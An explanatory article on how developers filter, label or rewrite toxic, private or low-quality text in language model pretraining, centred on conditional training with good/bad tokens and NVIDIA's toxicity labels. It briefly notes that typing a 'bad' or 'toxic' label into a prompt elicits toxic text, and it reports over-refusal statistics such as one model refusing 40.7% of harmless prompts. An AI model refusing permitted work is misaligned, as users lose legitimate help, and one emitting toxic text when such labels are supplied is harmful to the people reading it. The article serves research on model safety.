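# Labelling, rewriting or deleting harmful text in language model pretraining

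## What a language model learns from unwanted text, and what can be done about it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers build one in two stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the longer stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, most of it from the web. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it turns the model into an assistant. It consists of fine-tuning (further training) on example dialogues and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people or other models rate highly.

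The web contains abuse, private addresses, badly written code and instructions for hurting people, and some of this ends up in the pretraining text. Most developers remove a little of it with simple filters and deal with the consequences in post-training. A smaller body of research explores keeping the bad text but changing how it is presented to the model.

### Why a model repeats what it reads

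Pretraining works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Write a text as a sequence x = (x₁, …, xₙ). The chain rule of probability splits the probability of the whole text into next-token predictions:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

At each position in a text, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. This objective doesn't measure the quality of the text, so if the next word of a forum post is a slur, a model that expected the slur gets a better score. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting models as ones that "imitate internet text", including its faults.

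A language model learns to imitate kinds of writers as well as their phrases, because knowing what sort of person is writing makes the next word easier to predict. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that internal directions for character traits appear very early in pretraining, though nobody trained the model to form them. Directions taken from the pretrained model still steered its behaviour after post-training.

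A language model can learn to produce toxic text even when little of its training data is toxic. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) ran the training corpus of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, through Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, which classified about 4.3% of the documents as toxic. They then had GPT-2 generate text from only a start symbol. In batches of 100 short samples, the most toxic sample scored 0.65 on average, where a score above 0.5 counts as toxic.

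Every method below depends on a scale like this one. Nobody can read hundreds of billions of tokens, so a classifier scores each passage and the developer picks a threshold for removal. Perspective's score is a probability. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) points out that it therefore measures the estimated likelihood that a passage is toxic, not how toxic the passage is. A passage at 0.7 need not be nastier than one at 0.5. The choice of threshold greatly affects how much text is left. In C4, a large web corpus, removing everything above 0.2 left 85% of the documents, while thresholds of 0.1 and 0.05 left 57% and 22%. Only 0.6% of C4 scores 0.5 or more, so a strict filter mostly removes text that is probably harmless by the classifier's own scores.

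Welbl and colleagues trained a separate model on each version. The chance of at least one toxic text in 25 unprompted samples was 16% with the full corpus and 4% with the strictest cut. Of the two middle cuts, the stricter one gave a higher chance (11% at 0.1, against 9% at 0.2), but removing toxic training text generally made toxic output less likely.

Other scores suit other kinds of harm. A count of names and phone numbers is enough for personal data. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) uses a rubric from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful), which covers fraud and dangerous instructions as well as rudeness.

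### Five things to do with a bad document

When the classifier flags an abusive forum post, developers usually leave it in the pretraining data and correct the model later. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) notes that most production systems still rely on this approach. It is easy to revise because developers can change the rules without pretraining again. Critics, including Maini and colleagues, argue that such training suppresses what the model learned without removing it.

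Filtering deletes the post, or the worst tokens in it, so the model never learns to predict that text. Developers often combine filtering with correction. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent example in which developers removed sexual content and scrubbed sensitive personal data before pretraining, then ran a separate round of safety post-training.

Labelling keeps the post word for word and adds a mark. The mark may be a control token, a special symbol placed before the text to indicate one of its properties. Training on text with such tokens is called conditional training. The mark may instead be a harmfulness tag placed inside the harmful passage. The model learns to predict this tag, so a high probability for it can serve as a warning while the model is writing.

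Rewriting replaces the harmful post with new text. In recontextualization, another language model retells the content, keeping the facts and adding explanation and warning. The worst material may instead become native refusal data, which consists of synthetic dialogues in which one person asks for the harmful thing and the other declines. These dialogues are mixed into the pretraining text.

The newest option, described in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026), leaves the document intact and inserts a short first-person reflection on the preceding text, in the voice of the assistant the model is meant to become. The model learns to predict both the document and the reflection.

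### One corpus, two distributions

A little probability shows what labelling does. Let c be a label, for instance "good" or "bad", attached to every sentence x. Then

p(x) = Σ p(c) p(x | c)

where the sum runs over the labels. In words, the corpus is a blend of good sentences and bad ones, each weighted by how common it is. Ordinary pretraining fits the left-hand side and so learns the blend. Conditional training puts c in front of each sentence and applies the same next-token objective, and the model now learns p(x | good) and p(x | bad) as separate distributions. At the time of use the developer supplies the "good" token, and the model continues from there.

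Take 1,000 sentences, 40 of them toxic. The classifier catches 36, misses 4 and raises no false alarms (real ones do worse). That leaves 964 sentences under the "good" label, 4 of them toxic. Assume also that the model learns its distributions perfectly. Ordinary pretraining then yields toxic text 40 times in 1,000, or 4%. Sampling under the "good" label yields it 4 times in 964, about 0.41%. The parts add back up to the whole:

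0.964 × (4/964) + 0.036 × 1 = 0.04

Deletion gives the same figure. A filtered model trains only on those 964 sentences, so it also produces toxic text 4 times in 964. By this calculation, labelling has no advantage over deletion.

The arithmetic leaves out what the labelled model learns from the 36 bad sentences. It trains on them with the same weights it uses to write under the "good" label, so whatever it learns from them about grammar, slang or the subject at hand is available there too. It can also still produce the bad sentences. The filtered model has neither this benefit nor this risk, because it was not trained on them.

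The identity also ignores the user's prompt. The figure of 0.41% applies only when the model generates text without one. Given a prompt, the model has to estimate p(x | good, prompt), and if the prompt is abusive, it makes abuse more likely while the label makes it less likely. The labelled corpus contains almost no examples of that combination, only the four sentences that the classifier missed. The output therefore depends on how the model generalizes, which the identity doesn't predict. An attacker who can type the "bad" token can elicit abuse even more easily. A filtered model given the same abusive prompt has seen little abuse that it could reproduce, but it may also be less able to recognize the prompt as abusive.

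### Where control codes came from

The technique began as a way to control style. *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation* (Ficler and Goldberg, 2017) labelled 2.77 million sentences from film reviews with six properties, such as sentiment, length and whether a professional had written them. The labels were rough (any sentence containing "I" or "my" counted as personal), but they lowered the model's perplexity on test sentences from 24.4 to 23.3. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. Supplying the wrong label for personal voice raised perplexity to 27.5.

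They also ran an early experiment that in effect compared labelling with deletion. For a given set of properties, they trained an ordinary model on only the matching sentences and compared it with the labelled model trained on everything. The labelled model predicted better when there were several properties and few matching sentences, but the ordinary model often did better when there were only one or two properties and many matches. Safety labelling seems closer to the second case, since it usually involves one property and most of the corpus counts as good. The experiment is limited evidence because it used a small recurrent network, an older design, and measured only prediction, but it does not support labelling.

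Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, took the idea to a model of 1.63 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and 140 gigabytes of text. They took their codes from information that came with the text anyway: the website, the discussion forum, the star rating of a review. Given the opening "A knife", the model wrote a scene with screaming under the horror code and a satisfied customer's remarks under the review code. They also ran the model backwards, with Bayes' rule:

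p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) p(c)

This ranks the parts of the training data by how likely each is to have produced a given sentence.

Gehman and colleagues then tried using codes to reduce toxicity. They continued GPT-2's training on about 150,000 documents, some of them marked as toxic or non-toxic, and asked for non-toxic text. With harmless prompts, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell only from 48% to 44%. Continuing the training on non-toxic documents alone instead lowered it to 23%. GPT-2 had already finished ordinary pretraining in both cases, so the comparison covers only labels added after pretraining. Korbak and colleagues later used labels from the start of pretraining and got a much better result.

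The same study shows that a prompt can largely override a label. CTRL was trained with its codes throughout, and without a prompt it wrote noticeably less toxic text under its Wikipedia code. When given harmless sentence openings from the web, it still produced something toxic within 25 attempts 44% of the time under that code, compared with 50% under its code for general web text.

### How researchers measure the difference

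For hostile prompts the standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR): the share of harmful requests or attacks with which a model complies. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, write it as

ASR = (1/|H|) Σ 1[Judge(answer to x) = unsafe]

where H is a set of harmful requests x, and the bracket counts 1 if the judge, usually another language model, calls the answer unsafe and 0 if it does not. Lower is safer.

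An attack success rate (ASR) depends heavily on how one counts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains that if a request succeeds with probability p on one try, it succeeds at least once in K tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 0.01 and 392 tries, the number used in one published attack, that probability is 98%. Minder and colleagues count an attack as successful if any of five answers is harmful, so a model that gives a harmful answer one time in ten scores about 41% by their rule and 10% by a single-answer rule. Errors in judging the answers also distort the rate. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems both truly fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. Comparing ASRs from different studies is therefore not very informative, and the comparisons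 worth trusting are between models that one team tested in the same way.

A model can reach an attack success rate of zero by refusing everything, so researchers also measure over-refusal, which is how often a model declines harmless requests. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 openly available models and found almost no correlation between the two rates (r = −0.032). Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of toxic ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both.

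Customers often fine-tune a finished model on their own data, so its safety also has to last through fine-tuning. Even benign fine-tuning, which uses data with no harmful content and no examples of refusal, can weaken refusals. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of them. General instruction data caused most of the damage, while GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, caused little in every model but one. The pretraining studies by Maini and colleagues and by Sam and colleagues both use GSM8K as their benign fine-tuning test. It may be one of the milder tests available, although the small conventionally pretrained model of Maini and colleagues did badly on it.

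Deletion is also hard to compare with other interventions because it changes two things at once. It removes the harmful text, and other text takes its place in the training budget. Korbak and colleagues, for example, filled the gap by repeating the remaining documents. A data-matched comparison gives every model the same underlying text in the same order and varies only the intervention. Minder and colleagues do this by leaving the harmful documents in the filtered model's data stream and masking the loss on them, so those tokens never adjust the weights. All their models then go through identical post-training. This control has a small drawback. The filtered model learns from 5.5% fewer tokens, the harmful documents' share of the data, whereas a real developer would have replaced those documents with others.

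## The case for labelling every sentence: pretraining with human preferences

Korbak and colleagues made the fullest early case for keeping bad text and marking it. They argue that safety filters placed on top of a finished model miss a good deal of bad output. Fine-tuning, they say, works against what the model has already learned, and language models are slow to forget their training data, especially larger ones. Deleting bad text before training avoids both problems, but they argue that it severely damages a model's abilities, at a time when developers are already short of good text. They add that a narrower corpus can make a model less robust and amplify existing social biases. They conclude that developers should build human preferences into pretraining and keep text that violates them in the corpus.

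"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" argues that a model can learn from a passage without reproducing passages like it, even though pretraining teaches imitation. An insulting reply on a repair forum may still explain the repair, and untidy code still shows how a library works. The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from recordings of past behaviour, much of it mediocre. If each recording has a score, the program can learn which actions go with which scores, and its developer can then ask for actions that go with a high score. Conditional training applies this method to the sentences in the pretraining text.

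In a doctoral thesis that includes the same study, Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, describes the result with Bayes' rule:

p(x | good) ∝ p(x) · p(good | x)

The first factor is the distribution of web text, and the second is the scorer's rating of each piece of it. Korbak prefers this to training a model to get the highest possible score, because nobody can be sure the scoring function is right, and a model that maximizes a flawed one tends to exploit its flaws. A model that stays close to human writing is less likely to do so. This argument is reasonable but limited, since any kind of insult the scorer wrongly passes stays in the "good" distribution. Conditional training doesn't favor that insult over other sentences that pass, whereas a model that maximizes the score might learn to produce little else.

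### From raw text to a labelled corpus

Write a document as a series of sentences, x = (s₁, …, sₙ). Ordinary pretraining maximizes

L_plain(x) = Σ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the sentences. Each term is the log probability that the model gives to a sentence after reading the earlier ones, and is itself a sum over the tokens in that sentence. Every sentence counts, whatever its content.

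Conditional training changes the training text but not the training procedure. Suppose a forum post reads, "The chain slips on the smallest gear. Only a moron would miss why. Replace the chain and the cassette together." A program splits the post into its three sentences (it would split computer code into lines). A scorer then gives each sentence a reward R(s), where higher is better. For toxicity, the reward is minus the probability that the sentence is toxic. The three probabilities here might be 0.0004, 0.95 and 0.0007.

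The next step is to compare each reward with a threshold t. A sentence whose reward is at or above t gets a "good" token in front of it, and any other sentence gets a "bad" token. For toxicity, Korbak and colleagues chose a threshold that corresponds to a probability of 0.00056. The first sentence of the post therefore gets the good token and the insult gets the bad one. The third sentence is harmless advice, but it also gets the bad token because its probability, 0.0007, is slightly above 0.00056.

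The model then trains on the labelled text in the usual way:

L_cond(x) = log p(c₁, s₁, c₂, s₂, …, cₙ, sₙ)

Here cᵢ is the label of sentence i. The labels are part of the sequence, so the model learns to predict them along with the words. Korbak and colleagues left a random 1% of sentences without a label, which slightly improved the model's general abilities with almost no loss of safety. They also report that labelling each sentence worked substantially better than giving a whole document one label, the method used for the earlier control-code model CTRL.

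To generate text, the developer gives the model a start symbol followed by the good token and lets it continue. Because the model has learned to predict labels, it could write a bad token after its first sentence and then write text to match. For toxicity and personal data, Korbak and colleagues prevented this by setting the probability of both tokens to zero. For Python code, they blocked only the bad token, let the model write a good token before each new line, and removed the good tokens afterwards.

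Because of blocking, the second and later sentences of a sample in the toxicity task have no label, even though only about 1% of training sentences were unlabelled. The effect of the first label has to carry over to the rest of the sample. The low scores reported below suggest that it did, at least for samples of up to 128 tokens.

### Other uses of the same score

A developer who has scored every sentence can do other things with the scores, and Korbak and colleagues tried four of them. Filtering applies the threshold to whole documents:

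L_filter(x) = log p(x) if the average of R(s₁), …, R(sₙ) is above t, and 0 otherwise

Documents with too low an average score were removed, and the rest were repeated until the model had trained on the same total number of tokens.

Unlikelihood training keeps the bad sentences and trains the model away from them:

L_unlikelihood(x) = Σ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁) + α Σ log(1 − p(w | earlier text))

The first sum runs over sentences above the threshold and works like ordinary training. The second runs over every token w in the remaining sentences and rewards the model for giving that token a low probability. α sets the strength of the second sum. If the model gives a token in a bad sentence a probability of 0.9, the term is log 0.1, or about −2.3, which is a heavy penalty. At a probability of 0.01, the term is about −0.01, which is negligible. But most words in an insulting sentence are ordinary,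 and this objective discourages the model from predicting those too.

Reward-weighted regression uses no threshold. It trains on everything but gives better sentences more weight:

L_RWR(x) = Σ exp(R(sᵢ)/β) · log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

The number β controls how sharply the weight falls as the reward falls. The toxicity experiments used β = 1 and rewards between −1 and 0, so the weights lie between about 0.37 and 1, and even the most toxic sentence possible counts for more than a third as much as a clean one. The personal data experiments used β = 10 and a reward equal to minus the number of detected items per character. A 50-character sentence with one e-mail address has a reward of −0.02 and a weight of 0.998. At these settings the method is close to ordinary pretraining, which may explain why it did little to reduce bad output.

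Advantage-weighted regression refines this. The model also learns to estimate the expected reward at each point in a text, and the weight depends on how far a sentence's reward exceeds that estimate.

### Three tasks and two yardsticks

Korbak and colleagues used the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters, and trained each model from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. Under the scaling laws of the time, that was the most efficient amount of text for a model this size. They tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each combination of task and objective.

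The toxicity task used 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Detoxify, an openly available classifier trained on online comments and about as large as the language models being trained, scored the sentences. The paper defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that might drive someone out of a discussion. This definition covers rudeness much better than danger, so a politely worded recipe for a poison would probably not be labelled toxic.

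The personal-data task used the same amount of text from the Pile and a detector called Scrubadub. Scrubadub finds patterns such as e-mail addresses, phone numbers, credit card numbers and dates of birth, and uses a language-processing tool to find the names of people, places and organizations. A history of the French Revolution therefore scores high for personal data, even though it reveals nothing private about any living person.

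The third task used 1.5 million Python files from GitHub. A program called pycodestyle counted violations of PEP8, the official Python style guide, which covers matters like spacing and line length. Code can satisfy the style guide and still be wrong or insecure, so the task is only a rough stand-in for the problem of models writing bad code.

One yardstick was the misalignment score, which is the reward with its sign reversed. They generated 4,096 samples from each model, with no prompt other than the start symbol (and the good token for the labelled model), and averaged the scores. The other measured general ability by comparing each model with GPT-3, which at 175 billion parameters was over a thousand times larger. They sampled 4,096 short texts from GPT-3 and calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

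KL ≈ (1/N) Σ log [p_GPT-3(xₖ) / p(xₖ)]

Here N is the number of texts and p(xₖ) is the probability that the small model gives to the k-th text. The value is low when the small model predicts GPT-3's writing well. For code, they replaced GPT-3 with Codex, a related model trained on programs.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that this second measure is biased. GPT-3 learned by plain imitation, so some of its samples are rude and many include names. A model that has learned to avoid such text gives those samples a lower probability. This raises the KL divergence and so appears as a loss of ability, even though it is the change the developers wanted. Korbak and colleagues therefore also gave the models standard tests.

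### What labelling achieved

On toxicity, samples from the ordinary model scored 0.0141 on average, and samples from the labelled model scored 0.0011, about thirteen times lower. The paper also estimated the highest score expected in 25 samples, because an average can hide rare but severe failures. Labelling produced a similar-sized improvement on this measure, larger than that of any other objective. In the personal-data task, the labelled model ended with about one detected item per 770 characters. Scores for labelling and for filtering were still falling at the end of training, which suggests that more data would have lowered them further.

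Labelling also gave the best balance between clean output and general ability. On toxicity, it beat every other modified objective on both measures. On the other two tasks, any method that beat it on one measure did worse on the other, and no other method achieved this on all three tasks. Filtering came first or second for clean output each time, and produced cleaner Python than labelling. On personal data and Python, however, it ended up further from GPT-3 or Codex than any other method. Unlikelihood training reduced toxicity considerably but did little for the other tasks. The two regression methods reduced bad output only slightly and lost considerable ability.

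The standard tests support labelling less clearly. In LAMBADA, a model has to predict the last word of a passage. The labelled models slightly exceeded the ordinary ones in accuracy on both text tasks, while most of the other methods lost accuracy, particularly in the toxicity task. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tests for which researchers fine-tune the model on each test separately. It measures what a model has learned about language and does not involve writing any text, so it bears directly on the claim that models learn something useful from bad text. These are the average scores that Korbak and colleagues obtained over eight GLUE tests:

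| Pretraining objective | Toxicity models | Personal-data models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Labelling | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

An untrained model of the same design averages 53.4, so most of these differences are small. On toxicity, labelling leads filtering by 0.4 points, which is less than the variation between repeated fine-tuning runs. The whole lead comes from one test, CoLA, in which the model judges whether sentences are grammatical. Labelling scored 33.4 on it and filtering scored 29.9. Filtering did better on five of the other seven tests. These results are weak evidence that a model needs toxic text to understand language.

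The personal-data results favour labelling more, since it beat filtering on all eight tests, though several of the margins are tiny. A likely reason is that Scrubadub defines personal data broadly. A filter that penalizes the names of people, places and organizations tends to remove news and reference text, which is probably a worse loss than abusive comments. Unlikelihood training and advantage-weighted regression still scored slightly higher than labelling here.

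The batch sizes used in the toxicity task may make the two regression methods look worse at learning language than they are. Both used batches sixteen times larger than the other methods did, which meant fewer weight updates for the same amount of text. In the personal-data task, both used the ordinary batch size, and their GLUE scores were much higher. Korbak and colleagues chose the batch sizes by tuning, so the problem may have been unavoidable.

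Labelling did worst on HumanEval, a set of programming problems with automatic tests. All the modified objectives tended to score below plain training, and only filtering caught up, when models had 100 attempts at each problem. Filtering and both regression methods matched or beat labelling. The label format may have contributed to labelling's poor result. Nearly every line of code in training began with a label, but on HumanEval the researchers gave the model one "good" label at the start and blocked it from generating "good" or "bad" labels after that, so it had to write whole programs in a format it had rarely seen. They did not test this explanation.

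Labelling made the vocabulary of the samples somewhat less varied, as filtering did to a lesser degree, but neither caused the repetitive text that sometimes results from training a model hard towards a goal. In further experiments, labelling from the start gave cleaner output than adding the labels late in training. The labelled models also resisted hostile prompts better than ordinary models did, although unlikelihood training did better still on toxicity.

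### What the threshold does

Korbak and colleagues tried several values of t for both labelling and filtering, and picked the ones that gave the best combination of clean output and closeness to GPT-3. In replies to readers of their summary of the study, they explained that with the value chosen for labelling, only about the safest 5% of sentences got the good token and the rest got the bad one. For filtering, they kept the best-scoring 25% of documents and trained on them about four times.

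The 5% figure presumably refers to toxicity. The labelling threshold in the other two tasks was zero, so any sentence with no detected personal data and any line with no style violation counted as good. The share labelled good in those tasks must therefore be larger than 5%.

Given these numbers, if 4% of sentences were toxic and all of them fell in the bad group, that group would still be only 4.2% toxic. The "bad" text is therefore almost the same as ordinary web text, while the good token marks a narrow and unusually bland part of the corpus, which fits the drop in variety. When a reader asked what the models did after the bad token, Korbak and colleagues replied that the models tended to write toxic text, but not always. They had not systematically compared the models' abilities under the two tokens.

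Labelling has an advantage over deletion when the developer's standard is strict. A developer who wants the model to write like the cleanest 5% of the corpus can label that 5% and still train on everything. Deleting the other 95% would mean repeating the remainder twenty times to train on the same amount of text.

Because the thresholds were so strict, the experiment provides little evidence about deleting harmful text specifically. The filter removed three-quarters of the documents, whereas only 0.6% of documents in the web corpus C4 reached the usual cut-off for toxicity when Welbl and colleagues scored it. Most of the deleted text was ordinary writing with a slightly higher score. The filtered model may have lost ability because it saw only a quarter as many different documents, and a developer with a milder filter might lose much less. The Pile also contained far more text than the study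 used, so Korbak and colleagues could have replaced the deleted documents with new ones that passed the filter. They instead repeated the documents they had kept, which reflects their concern that developers will run out of clean text, but not every developer is in that situation.

Filtering also works on whole documents, so one insult can lower the average score of a long, otherwise useful document enough for the filter to remove all of it. Labelling marks only the sentence containing the insult. The filter also had a looser threshold in the personal-data task. A sentence had to contain no detected items to count as good, but a document could average about one item per 3,500 characters and still pass the filter. The filtered model therefore trained on some personal data as if it were acceptable.

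Korbak calls this difference an "unfortunate mismatch" in a footnote to the thesis. The team chose not to delete single sentences because the model would then need further changes to write complete documents, so they did not test the closest alternative to their method. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) later compared removing individual tokens with removing whole documents.

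### One scorer for both jobs

Korbak and colleagues used the same scorer to label the training text and to grade the finished models. This makes every method that uses the labels look better than it is. If Detoxify misses some kind of insult, sentences containing it can get the good token. The model then learns to write them as good text, and Detoxify misses them again when it grades the model's samples.

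Grading with the same classifier that labelled the data can greatly overstate the improvement. In the earlier example of 1,000 sentences, where the classifier caught 36 of the 40 toxic ones, labelling cut toxic output from 4% to about 0.41%. If the same classifier does the grading, the ordinary model scores 3.6% and the labelled one scores zero, because the classifier misses the remaining toxicity. The true improvement in the experiment may likewise be smaller than thirteenfold, but we can't tell from these scores how much smaller. The study reports no human ratings or grades from a second classifier.

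*IF-GUIDE* (2025), in which other researchers study another way to reduce toxic output, treats this arrangement as a favourable case. It uses Detoxify both to filter the text for a comparison model and to evaluate the result, and calls this the "best-case defender".

The problem matters less for some of the comparisons. Filtering used the same scores as labelling and so had the same advantage, which makes the ranking of the two more trustworthy than the gap between either one and plain training. The problem also matters less for the Python task, because pycodestyle can check line length by counting characters and has few of the hidden flaws that a learned classifier has. Labelling greatly reduced toxicity, but on Python style, where the grading is most reliable, filtering produced the cleaner output.

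### Small models and two labels

These results are from 2023 and come from models that were small even then. Minder and colleagues have since tested related methods by pretraining models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The larger models have about 24 times as many parameters as those of Korbak and colleagues and were trained on about 150 times as much text.

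When a reader asked whether the findings would hold for models with billions of parameters, Korbak and colleagues said they were not sure, though they saw weak evidence for it because their scores kept improving with more data. A larger model can learn more from rare text, which should make the bad sentences more useful to it, but it can also remember more of their content. A 124-million-parameter model cannot give competent instructions for anything dangerous, so the study could not measure the risk that matters most for a large model. The measured differences are also less certain than they look, because the error bars on the GLUE scores come from fine-tuning each pretrained model three times and leave out variation between pretraining runs.

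Another limitation is that the method uses only two labels. A sentence with a toxicity score of 0.0007 gets the same token as one with 0.99, so the model gets no direct information about the difference. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers could mark several levels and several preferences at once. But they tested only one property per model, so their results don't show what happens when preferences conflict, such as when the most useful sentence in a document contains a phone number. Korbak raises a related problem with the scores, which is that people disagree about what they prefer. In two well-known studies of human feedback, raters agreed with each other only 68% and 72% of the time. A single score hides that disagreement, and a threshold then turns the score into a firm label.

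Some labels, like CTRL's, come with the text and need no scorer. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) also used labels of this kind, based on web addresses. Such labels can take many values, but they describe a whole source, so they cannot separate an insult from the repair advice in the same post.

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, built directly on the good and bad tokens and replaced them with hundreds of labels. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a language model's internal activity into many separate features, most of which people can try to describe in words. They sorted and merged these features into a list of 844 topics and qualities. For each stretch of training text, they gave the new model a list of some of the features that were present and some that were absent.

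They also moved the labels out of the text. In an ordinary model, the probability of the next token depends on what kind of text the model takes itself to be continuing:

p(next token | context) = Σ p(next token | context, f) · p(f | context)

Here f stands for a kind of text, such as an encyclopedia article or a forum post, and the sum runs over all the kinds. The second factor depends on the context, so whoever writes the context can influence it. A few sentences in the style of a forum post may be enough to make the model write like one. If the developer supplies f directly, the second factor drops out. The good token does this in principle, but it is one token in the same stream as the user's words, and a long prompt can weaken its effect. Castillo and colleagues put their labels through a separate part of the network, which the text-writing part can read but not change.

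A 400-million-parameter version was easier to steer than a conventional model of the same size trained by the same recipe, and it was harder for an adversary to steer back. This supports the general idea of teaching control during pretraining, but it does not show how much the richer labels contributed, because the architecture also changed.

Castillo and colleagues also point out a practical drawback of choosing a few labels by hand. The choice comes before pretraining, so a developer who labels for toxicity and later wants to control something else has to start again. With the original method, Korbak and colleagues had to train a separate model for each of their three tasks. Castillo and colleagues try to avoid this by using a broad list of features.

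## Labelling part of the corpus: NVIDIA's toxicity instructions and PaLM 2's control tokens

Unlabelled text is unusual input for a model trained with a label on almost every sentence. But most of what people give a model, such as questions, test items and articles to summarize, has no label. Korbak and colleagues suspected that this mismatch explained some of the ability their labelled models lost, so they left 1% of sentences unlabelled.

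Two projects from 2023 labelled much less of their training text. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA left about two-thirds of their text unlabelled in one version of their method and nearly four-fifths in the other. Their paper, *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), describes the procedure and results in detail. Google published far less about the method used in the other project, its commercial language model PaLM 2.

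### From scores to labels

The NVIDIA team cut a corpus of 339 billion tokens, mostly web pages, into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each sample for toxicity with Perspective API. They cut the documents first because a document's score can differ widely from the scores of its parts. In a check on ten documents, one scored 0.09 as a whole, but its pieces averaged 0.21 when it was cut every 2,000 characters and 0.24 when it was cut every 5,000. A label based on the whole document could therefore be wrong for the passage that follows it.

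About 4.1% of the samples scored 0.5 or higher, and 34.6% scored below 0.1. The procedure labels only samples from these two groups:

- A sample that scores 0.5 or higher gets a toxic label with probability 0.9.
- A sample that scores below 0.1 gets a non-toxic label with probability q.
- Every other sample stays as it was.

Because of the random omissions, the model also trains on some clearly toxic and clearly clean text without a label.

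The team tried two kinds of label. MEDA (metadata augmentation) puts a score in front of the sample. The score is always "toxicity: 0.1" or "toxicity: 0.5", so a sample that scored 0.8 still gets 0.5. INST (instruction) uses plain English, such as "This is a non-toxic post." The team set q to 0.5 for MEDA and 0.9 for INST. In both versions, 3.7% of the samples got a toxic label. The share that got a non-toxic label was 17.3% under MEDA and 31.1% under INST.

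Both kinds of label consist of ordinary words such as "toxic", which a developer can hardly strip from users' prompts the way they could strip a special token. Anyone who writes the prompt can therefore add the toxic label, which Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge would make the model produce toxic text.

### What the absence of a label teaches

With most of the corpus unlabelled, the model learns a third distribution besides the toxic and non-toxic ones:

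p(x | no label) ∝ p(x) · p(no label | x)

Under INST, the unlabelled text consists of the whole middle group (61.3% of the corpus), a tenth of the clean group (3.5%) and a tenth of the toxic group (0.4%). Toxic samples make up about 0.6% of the unlabelled text, compared with 4.1% of the corpus. In effect, a missing label is a sign to the model that the text is probably neither very clean nor very toxic. A model that learned the three distributions perfectly should be nearly as safe without a label as a model trained on filtered data.

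### Results with and without the label

The team trained models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters, each on 96 million or 150 million samples, and later trained some with 8.3 billion parameters. For the filtered dataset, the team replaced every sample that scored above 0.5 for toxicity with a non-toxic one, so the models trained on it had the same number of samples as the others.

The toxicity test used about 100,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts. Each model continued every opening 25 times, with at most 20 tokens per continuation. The table gives the share of openings that got at least one toxic continuation. "With label" means the team put the non-toxic label in front of the opening.

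| Model and training samples | Ordinary | Filtered | MEDA, no label | MEDA, with label | INST, no label | INST, with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 357M, 96M samples | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 357M, 150M samples | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 1.3B, 96M samples | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| 1.3B, 150M samples | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
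| 8.3B, 150M samples | 0.35 | 0.28 | not tested | not tested | 0.30 | 0.11 |

Averaged over the first four rows, INST with its instruction cut the probability of toxic output by 61%, MEDA with its label by 54% and filtering by 17%. Without the instruction or label, INST cut it by only 8% and MEDA by 11%. So about seven-eighths of INST's improvement depends on someone supplying the instruction, and when nobody does, filtering works better than either method. The 8.3-billion-parameter model shows the same pattern. INST cut the probability by 70% with the instruction and 13% without it, while filtering cut it by 20%.

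A company that runs its own model can put the instruction in front of every request, but someone who downloads the weights can leave it out. The results measured without the instruction therefore matter more for an openly released model.

INST without a label did much worse than filtering, which is odd because its unlabelled training text contained almost no toxic samples. What the model learned from toxic samples under the toxic label may have affected its unlabelled writing, which is the risk of training one set of weights on everything. Or the unlabelled training text may have been ruder on average than the filtered corpus, because INST moved nine-tenths of the cleanest samples under the non-toxic label. Versions of INST that labelled fewer clean samples give the second explanation a little support, since their reduction in toxicity without a label was slightly larger, at about 10%.

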